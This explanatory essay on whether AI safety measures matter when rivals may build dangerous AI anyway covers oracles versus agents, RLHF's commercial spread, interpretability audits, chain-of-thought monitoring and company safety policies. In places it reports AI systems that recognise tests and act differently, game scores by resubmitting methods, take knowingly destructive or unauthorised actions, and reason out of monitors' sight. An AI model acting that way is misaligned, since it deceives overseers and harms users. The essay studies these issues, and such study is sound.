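A commenter replied to Byrnes that having a person read the AI's output may make little difference. The commenter quoted *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which describes how people come to follow a machine's advice automatically once it has a good record, and how officials can avoid blame by doing what it recommends. Schools have dismissed teachers, and courts have given harsher sentences, partly because of statistical models, sometimes when the people involved had plausible reasons to doubt the results. Some military robots detect snipers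 and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, arming the robot would change little in practice.

Governments and companies also have reasons to remove the person altogether. The passage mentions that remotely piloted drones need satellite links that an enemy can jam, that air combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, and that bored drone operators have accidents. An air force that had agreed to use only oracles would feel these pressures every day, especially if it suspected its rivals of cheating.

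The same commenter doubted that anyone could say where the rule begins to apply. Byrnes wanted to ban only agents with a broad understanding of the world and to allow narrow ones, such as factory robots, though he wasn't sure where to draw the line. A company that had profited from years of upgrades would insist that its next one was still narrow, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade. The commenter quoted Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who argued in 2012 that no government would force search engines back to the standard of 1997, and that a government couldn't easily stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved formula with a better learning program.

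Byrnes conceded part of this. He had argued that one coordination problem was harder than another, but he agreed that the comparison would be pointless if nobody could solve either.

Another commenter suggested that governments regulate computer chips instead. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and large computing centres use too much electricity to hide easily. Strict limits might cripple AGI research while leaving existing narrow AI alone, without anyone having to inspect programmers' code. The commenter warned that people might still accumulate unused computing power, which could lead to a sudden jump in AI later. Chip limits would avoid some arguments about definitions, but they would lose the advantage that Byrnes claimed for oracles, because they apply to oracles and agents alike and would be just as useful to a world that had chosen well-behaved agents.

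Someone also asked whether Siri would become an agent if it could call an ambulance. Byrnes said it would, and that an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection. By that definition, the flight-booking systems that companies now sell are agents, though their makers could call them narrow. In 2019, stopping at oracles would largely have meant not building future systems. Now it would also mean withdrawing existing products, or distinguishing them from the agents Byrnes wanted to ban.

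### What Byrnes thought later

In 2022 Byrnes added a note to the post, calling it old, partly mistaken and "certainly not reflective of my current thinking." He didn't specify in the note which arguments he had given up. In later writing he still expects tool AI to help with safety, but he thinks it would be too weak to solve the main problem before some other group builds an agent. He believes agents can come up with new ideas and inventions in a way that non-agentic AI can't. This is close to Gwern's intelligence argument, and it undermines Byrnes's earlier claim that oracles could provide most of the benefits of AGI.

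He applies the objection to more than tools. He raises it against an AI that knows only mathematics, and against methods that restrict what an untrusted AI can output, because these too might leave the AI too weak to help before another group builds something dangerous. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, another of his posts from 2022, applies it to alignment, arguing that careless developers and competition are likely to produce misaligned AGI even if somebody knows how to build an aligned one. In his later view, an aligned agent has an advantage over a tool because it may be powerful enough to do something about other groups' dangerous AI.

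### MacDermott's complaint

The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott complained on LessWrong that critics of non-agentic AI switch between two claims. They start with the bold claim that safe non-agentic AI is difficult to build. When challenged, they retreat to the claim that somebody else will surely build agents, which is much easier to defend. MacDermott thought that if the first claim is false, it is an excellent plan to build an oracle and ask it how to avoid the danger from other people's agents.

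In reply, someone quoted Gwern's statement that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents. MacDermott asked whether this wasn't a perfect example of the fallback claim. He allowed that it might support a third claim, that it is hard to build a safe oracle *before* somebody else builds an agent. He wasn't sure this was true, since misaligned agents might be less useful to their owners, and reinforcement learning might be harder than other training. Even if it is true, a laboratory that is too slow needs more money or an agreement that gives it more time, rather than the better research it would need if it couldn't make its oracle honest.

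Other replies defended the bold claim. One person said that nobody knows what should go on inside an oracle to make it answer questions safely. MacDermott suggested adding a question-answering component to a large predictive model. He thought the remaining difficulty was rewarding true answers over flattering ones, and that several other alignment problems disappear without agency. Another person worried about self-fulfilling predictions. MacDermott proposed never training the system on outcomes that its own predictions could have influenced, but this critic answered that a superintelligent predictor could work out for itself that self-fulfilling predictions were possible. The critic imagined an oracle predicting that a hostile AI will take over and fill the oracle's input with text designed to corrupt it. To complete the prediction, the oracle would write that text and corrupt itself. MacDermott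 found this far-fetched, and said he would gladly trade the usual worries about agents for worries like this.

None of these technical replies depends on what other developers do. If they are right, an oracle would be dangerous even if only one laboratory were building AI. Refuting them would not weaken the objection that others will build it anyway.

### Oracles compared with aligned agents

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), states a blunt version of the objection. He writes that building a very weak system is not enough, because somebody will later build a stronger one. He adds that "a sponge is very passively safe" but will not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

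Yudkowsky's "sponge" is any system too weak to affect what other developers do. An oracle that could explain how to build a safe agent would not be a sponge, though he would expect anything that capable to be dangerous itself. He applies the same test to aligned agents, because he thinks alignment succeeds only if the aligned AI can do something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. His example of the power required is destroying all the world's AI chips, though he says he doesn't advocate it. An aligned assistant that just serves its customers well would fail this test, as a weak oracle would.

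In another LessWrong exchange, one person warned that people would turn tools into agents. A commenter replied that anyone with an aligned AGI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. Since the danger "seems omnipresent," the commenter thought it was hardly an argument against any particular line of alignment research. The person who gave the warning agreed, and had not meant it as one.

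A few people go further and claim that tools make matters worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when dangerous agents arrive, language models good at planning will be ready for them to use. Since people will build agents anyway, the post considers whether it would be better to speed up agents and slow down tools, so that the first agents have less help. The argument applies to more than oracles, because the post also doubts the value of alignment work that makes present tools more useful, unless that work applies directly to the later agents. But if developers can choose to speed up agents, they may also be able to delay them and use the time to make them safer.

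A competitor still gives up more by building oracles than by building aligned agents, because oracles can't do customers' work for them. So as long as adoption is voluntary, the "others will build it anyway" objection is stronger against oracles, unless they turn out to be much cheaper or easier to make safe.

With an enforceable agreement, Byrnes's clear rule could reverse this, but Gwern's arguments imply that breaking the rule would also be more profitable. In an example with invented numbers to compare these two effects, a company that breaks an agreement keeps its profit if nobody notices, and otherwise loses the profit and pays a $40 million fine. If agents are legal but must keep their effects small, cheating might bring in $10 million with a 20% chance of discovery. The company would then break even on average, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0.

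Under a rule that allows only oracles, inspectors might catch 70% of cheats, but an agent built in secret might be worth $50 million. If a cheat who is caught loses $40 million, cheating would lose 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 50 = $13 million on average, and the clearer rule would be the better deterrent. If the agent were worth $150 million, cheating would instead gain an average of $17 million.

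## Alignment training: a safety method that spread because it paid

A safety method that developers want for their own products can spread without inspectors or fines. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give the answers people prefer. Researchers worried about advanced AI did much of the early work on it at OpenAI, and within a few years OpenAI's main rivals were using it too, though no law or agreement required them to.

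### How the method works

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other stories to write. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI corrected this with the help of about 40 contractors:

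1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.
2. The model gave several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

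The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the first to the second. If the first scores 3 and the second scores 1, the odds are e² to 1, a probability of about 88%. Ranking makes good use of the contractors' time, because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

A model rewarded in this way may discover strange answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model that the demonstrations had produced:

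adjusted score = reward − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability after step 1)

If the model becomes ten times as likely to give an answer, training subtracts 2.3 × β from that answer's reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI called the new models InstructGPT. The researchers tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of the training. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

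The gains in safety were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no less toxic without that instruction, and it was no less biased. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The researchers had put helpfulness to the user first during training, and they thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation might be that it usually obeyed harmful instructions.

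RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax and warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption." They removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on a few tests. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3.

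For a company selling access to a model, those losses matter much less than producing answers that people prefer to those of a model a hundred times larger. On balance, RLHF was a safety method with a commercial benefit, because a company that refused to use it would have had a worse product.

### How other developers came to use it

*What just happened?*, an online essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes part of how RLHF spread. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for this kind of work on language models, moved to DeepMind and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, published its own version.

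Developers of open-weight models then adopted the method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, note that Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, and that Tülu 3 later used roughly 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Researchers also simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes one variant that trains the model directly on such pairs, without a separate reward model, and another that needs only a judgment of whether a single answer is desirable.

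RLHF spread to other companies partly for reasons other than its usefulness. Its first adopters outside OpenAI included people who had worked on it there or already cared about alignment, so their choice is weak evidence of how a rival indifferent to alignment would behave. Meta's adoption is better evidence, since it came after OpenAI's ChatGPT had shown how popular a well-behaved chatbot could be.

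### What an aligned model leaves undone

RLHF makes one model behave as its trainers want, and other trainers may want something else. InstructGPT learned the preferences of OpenAI's contractors, who were following OpenAI's instructions. An army could use the same three steps with raters who reward help with weapons. A company could also train its model to be polite without training it to refuse harmful requests. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen writes that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have few or no safeguards against biological weapons.

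Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. Esvelt concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to produce such agents, no matter how well the models' makers had safeguarded them. His experiment predates today's models and doesn't show how dangerous they would be after similar retraining. But the retraining cost far less than collecting a million human comparisons, so even a terrorist group with little money could afford it.

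A company that keeps its weights secret can at least stop its customers from removing the safety training. Safety training on an open-weight model protects the users who leave it in place, but does very little to protect everyone else from those who remove it.

### Whether RLHF sped up the race

Critics of the method mainly object to its commercial success. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and because an AI might behave well until people could no longer stop it. But most researchers he spoke to then thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so people would start on the harder problems.

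Christiano's critics said RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more profitable. He replied that simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

People usually cite the premise that others will do it anyway to belittle safety work, but Christiano used it to defend some. A commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF regardless, Christiano's work had done no good either. The reply was that doing things sooner matters, which is true of the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers had an extra year to study it and companies had an extra year to sell better products.

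Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the harm was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and to the public's ignorance of how good language models already were.

In the discussion under the post, Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed, though both relied on guesses they had no way to test. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted this, and guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka still thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as most AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

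They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT would have done as well if OpenAI had trained it only on demonstrations of good dialogue. *What just happened?* argues that it wouldn't have, because a small InstructGPT model beat the much larger GPT-3. But that GPT-3 hadn't been trained on demonstrations either. In a better comparison from the same study, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against an equally large model trained only on demonstrations. The later training steps clearly improved the answers, but this result doesn't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without them.

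The essay speculates that the ChatGPT team justified the launch by thinking that someone else would do it if they didn't. It says that this would most likely have been another group of researchers who said they cared about alignment and were telling themselves the same thing. If so, the prediction was partly self-fulfilling, and these groups might have done better to talk to each other.

Nielsen's criticism covers most alignment work. He calls it "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it when it makes their products more acceptable to customers and governments. He thinks this work brings dangerous capabilities closer, while nobody has much commercial reason to pay for defences that protect all of society. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is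 wrong.

Christiano suggested in the discussion that the number of people ChatGPT drew into the field might matter more than the weeks it saved. In the five-developer example, if RLHF cut each developer's risk from 10% to 8%, the total would fall from 41% to 34%. But if its profits attracted two more developers, each also at 8%, the total would rise to 44%, which is higher than before RLHF existed. If RLHF had instead cut each developer's risk to 5%, the total would be 30% even with all seven. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, so the claim that RLHF backfired is possible but unproven.

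### Automated alignment researchers

A more recent project tried to make alignment training cheap enough for AI to do most of the research. Chen and colleagues gave five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to correct a single fault in a small open-weight model. Each copy read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the results to plan its next attempt. The researchers repeated this for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to disguised harmful requests. They measured success as:

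share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest in 40% of test cases and training raised this to 91%, the method closed 85% of the gap.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The average for deception was 85%, compared with 20% for methods that experienced human researchers had proposed. The comparison was uneven because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The AI's methods also improved behaviour on tests it had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

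Other developers could use this work. Chen and colleagues published the code and tests, and the models they improved included some from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, which should keep the alignment tax low, at least for those abilities. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run. Anthropic says it released the system so that others could "align their own models". Zhang, Sleight and Benton had released a similar tool in March, with *A3* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic names no other company that has used its system, so it is too early to say whether it will spread as RLHF did.

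Chen and colleagues first called their report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, those that people already know how to test for. The AI uses a method's test score to improve it, so it can't work on a fault that has no test. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also caught the AI cheating in 2.4% of its 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

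*What just happened?* objects to the whole approach, arguing that an AI that is good at alignment research will also be good at making AI more capable, so this work will speed up the race more than its supporters expect. A rival might then adopt the automated researcher for its own reasons and have it spend little time on alignment.

### Whether methods against catastrophe would spread

RLHF shows that alignment work at one company can affect the others, so the futility claim fails as a general objection to alignment. The insufficiency claim still holds, because a developer can leave out the safety training or remove it from someone else's model. Alignment is in much the same position as scientist AI on both claims, except that a company using alignment has the commercial advantage of still having an agent to sell.

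That advantage depends on customers noticing the difference. They could see the effect of RLHF in almost every answer from InstructGPT, but they would see no benefit from a method that prevents a rare disaster. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in a million tasks. A company that tested it on 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, so a rival that skipped the precaution could show its customers equally good results.

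Some dangerous tendencies also annoy customers. A business that asks an agent to repair its software doesn't want it to tamper with the tests so that the faulty program passes, or to obey instructions a stranger has hidden in an email. Methods that prevent such behaviour could spread for the same reason RLHF did, and might also make catastrophes less likely. But raters can only reward honesty they can recognise. If an agent deceives them only when they can't check, they will keep giving it high scores unless something else, such as a tool for reading its internals, exposes the deception.

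Christiano and his colleagues hoped that RLHF would lead to methods for supervising AI whose work people can't judge on their own. According to one critic, in *What just happened?*, these methods have hardly appeared, and Anthropic has instead handed more and more of the checking to AI. If so, the research may have been too hard, or companies may mainly adopt the parts of alignment that improve their products.

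A catastrophe would kill developers too, which gives them one reason to adopt a safety method that their customers would never notice. That reason might be enough if the method cost almost nothing and the evidence for the danger were convincing. But each developer would pay the full cost of its own precautions and still be exposed to everyone else's mistakes. RLHF could have spread even with a substantial alignment tax because it brought in customers, whereas a method that only prevents catastrophes would need a tax close to zero or a law requiring every developer to use it.

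## Interpretability: tools that other developers must choose to use

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent. It might expose deception that human raters miss. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the goal to an MRI scan. Amodei wants developers to scan a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, correct what they find, and scan it again. But if a developer refuses to scan its models, it won't find any flaws this way, and everyone else will remain exposed to them.

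### How circuit tracing works

Amodei explains that language models learn more concepts than they have neurons, the network's basic units, so most neurons respond to a jumble of words. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons, called features, that each respond to one concept. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic found at most about 3% of them.

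Circuit tracing shows how features act on each other. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), works like this:

1. Researchers train a network called a transcoder to imitate part of the model's processing, using features that people can interpret. They put it in place of that part, which gives them a more readable copy of the model.
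2. They ask the copy the question and record which features become active, such as "Dallas" and "capital".
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. They discard the weak connections and label the rest. Here "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".
5. They change a feature and watch the output. If they replace "Texas" with "California", the model should answer "Sacramento".

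*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a Google model that also handles images, gives the formula for the contributions:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

If "Texas" has an activity of 4 and its connection to "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2.

The finished map, called an attribution graph, covers only one question. It also has gaps where the transcoders fail to reproduce what the model does. Anthropic's software, *circuit-tracer*, marks these gaps as errors. A plan to deceive could be in one of them, or appear only on a question that nobody traced.

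### An audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The company had used attribution graphs and other interpretability methods to assess the model. One concern was that the model might recognise tests and behave well only during them. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model said it was being tested less often than its predecessor did, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell without saying so.

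*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that found such cases before the model's release. One copy of the model describes the model's internal state in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state. But training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

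Anthropic therefore learned that one of its encouraging results was unreliable. It is less clear how much this mattered. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the model's awareness of tests wasn't yet distorting the results much. A model that recognises a test also may not behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

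Finding a fault also doesn't remove it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability showed the model was aware at the time that it was transgressing. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model was running without its cyber safeguards during the test, and attributes this and three similar incidents partly to alignment problems.

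If audits cut the risk at one of the five developers in the earlier example from 10% to 2%, the total risk would still be 36%, because scanning Claude doesn't reveal the faults in a rival's model.

### Published tools

Other developers can at least get the tools for free. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version that works on open-weight models, and Anthropic had already tried it on small models from Google and Meta. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, August 2025) announced a joint post on circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts the tools, the organisations had worked together to replicate and extend the method. The software now also supports transcoders trained at Meta.

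Anthropic isn't responsible for all of this activity. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses similar graphs to check each step of a model's reasoning, but adapts its tracing procedure from other researchers' work. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers still publishes new tools, though. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) released code for reading the concepts a model uses midway through its processing, and demonstrated it on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

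Researchers at rival companies therefore use and improve these tools, but a company can do that without using them to audit its own best model before release. OpenAI says it currently invests in three approaches to measuring alignment: fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. All three judge a model by its behaviour rather than its internals, although OpenAI has had free access to Anthropic's interpretability software since 2025. OpenAI may use interpretability for other purposes.

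### Evidence and inspection

Interpretability could also influence developers who never use it by changing their minds about the danger. Amodei writes that the case for expecting AI to seek power rests on theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others find laughable. He thinks the case rests on theory partly because nobody can yet catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitfully. Clear evidence that a common training method produces such thoughts would give every company that uses the method a reason to reconsider it.

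Some evidence of this kind has reached people outside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's discovery of features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in an earlier Mythos model to argue that controlling AI is becoming harder. There seems to be no public case of a rival changing its plans because of such a finding. Other kinds of evidence have had quicker effects. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Zvi says in *AI #194* that many people greatly changed their forecasts of when AI will become extremely powerful in response, though he thought they had overreacted.

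Inspection by outsiders or regulators would also cover developers who weren't persuaded to use interpretability tools themselves. But the inspectors would need access to the model's internals, which the developer controls, just as it controls whether a guardrail can block its agent. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it planned to have METR review its incidents independently, and Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that OpenAI has "somewhat embedded evaluators". Both arrangements give outsiders a closer look, but no regulator or independent evaluator appears to have published an interpretability audit of a company's unreleased model.

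In 2025, Amodei opposed making such audits compulsory because the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He suggested requiring companies to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were more careful. But a company that did no interpretability work could comply by disclosing that it did none.

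### Amodei's plan for dealing with rivals

Amodei accepts a large part of the objection. He calls AI progress inexorable and writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He believes people can still change the order in which things arrive, and he wants interpretability to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He said he would bet on a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years, but he also thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027.

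He hopes to move his rivals partly through competition. Anthropic would sell interpretability to industries that need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require them. He wrote that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves. There are some signs of demand. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two analysts at the bank Barclays about using interpretability to monitor AI. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

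RLHF spread because customers could see that it improved answers, but they will pay for interpretability mainly when they have to explain or monitor a decision. A lender may only need to know why its model refused a loan. A tool that explains the refusal won't necessarily show whether the model would deceive its developers, so competition could spread methods that do little to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei also expects interpretability to let AI do financial and safety-critical work that it is now kept out of. The extra revenue could speed up the AI race, as critics say RLHF's profits did.

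His plan for China relies on restricting its access to advanced chips. He thinks well-enforced export controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful AI. Without the controls, he expects the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, with incentives that make any slowdown "essentially impossible."

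But export controls don't restrain American companies. If Anthropic delayed a model by six months to examine it, OpenAI and Google would have as many chips as before and could use the time to overtake it. A national lead gives all the American companies room to slow down, but none of them can safely do so unless the others do too. Amodei's plan therefore still needs a domestic agreement or law.

### Doubts about the tools

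Many of the objections to interpretability would apply even if every developer used it. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued that it mostly explained behaviour after the fact and did little to predict it. He doubted it would help much in auditing models for deception, and warned that successful methods might also make AI more capable. The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepted three of Segerie's general reasons for doubt as valid, but argued that such a sweeping critique must show that interpretability would not noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures.

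The audit of Opus 4.6 counts against Segerie's doubts, because interpretability helped a developer discover something before release. But researchers have lowered their ambitions. Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead, since he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had turned to narrower problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says its team now gives more attention to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

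The narrower approach makes it easier to tell whether a rival would gain anything from interpretability. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability costs more than methods that read only a model's outputs, yet has to beat them on the same tests. That comparison may be unfair to research that aims at understanding, but a company deciding what to pay for would probably make it too.

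Nick Cammarata of Goodfire gave a more hopeful reassessment in October 2026. In 2023 he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda replied that a neuron for pointed objects might still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which can form about 47 billion pairs, so a list of what each neuron means on its own would leave most possible combinations unexamined.

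### Readable reasoning

Developers have to pay to acquire interpretability tools, but they already have a simpler way to see some of a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Its authors included Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

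*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the opportunity could disappear if a change in training rewards makes the reasoning harder to read, or if developers switch to latent reasoning, in which a model thinks in internal numbers instead of words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that keeping the reasoning readable might require extra steps in training, or a second model to translate it.

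Suppose latent reasoning made an agent 30% cheaper to run. A company whose agents still reasoned in words would have to charge more than its rivals or accept a smaller profit. All the companies might prefer that everyone keep readable reasoning, yet each would save money by giving it up. A conditional commitment could help if the companies could check that the others were keeping it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers a cheap check, in which any capable language model grades how easy the reasoning is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. Outsiders could use this check to compare companies if the companies let them see the full reasoning.

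In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey mentions this and a finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers from both companies helped write the 2025 paper.

Neither result shows that a company gave up readability to beat its rivals. A model has to reason in words only when a problem is hard enough, and as it becomes more capable, fewer problems are that hard. To keep its reasoning readable, a developer might then have to limit the model's abilities, a much greater sacrifice than adding a step to training. Lindsey cites the decline as a reason to develop tools that read a model's internals directly. Any developer whose agents stop writing down their reasoning would have the same reason to want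 those tools, if only to find out why an agent had damaged a customer's files.

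## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

The largest AI companies publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release without better protection. Some now use the objection in these policies to explain why they promise less than they otherwise would.

### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy lists dangerous things a model might become able to do, called capability thresholds, and commits the company to having certain protections ready by the time a model can do them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's protections at that level include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft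 of the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works similarly. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to put stronger safeguards in place.

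These policies are voluntary. OpenAI covers its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, and it describes some of its practices as going beyond the law. A company can change its own policy when its rivals are less careful than it had hoped.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Version 3.4, in effect since July, takes the same approach.

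Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers, so one company can't make it acceptable alone. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

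This argument starts from the insufficiency claim, which is true, and ends with the backfire claim, which needs much more evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it is relying on a forecast.

In the five-developer example, if one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls from 41% to 34%. The pause would backfire only if the risk at each of the other four rose from 10% to more than about 12.3%. That might happen if they had depended on the paused company's safety research, or if they became more reckless once it stopped competing. The more careful the paused company was, the smaller the rise would need to be. If its risk had been 5%, an increase to about 11.1% at each of the others would be enough.

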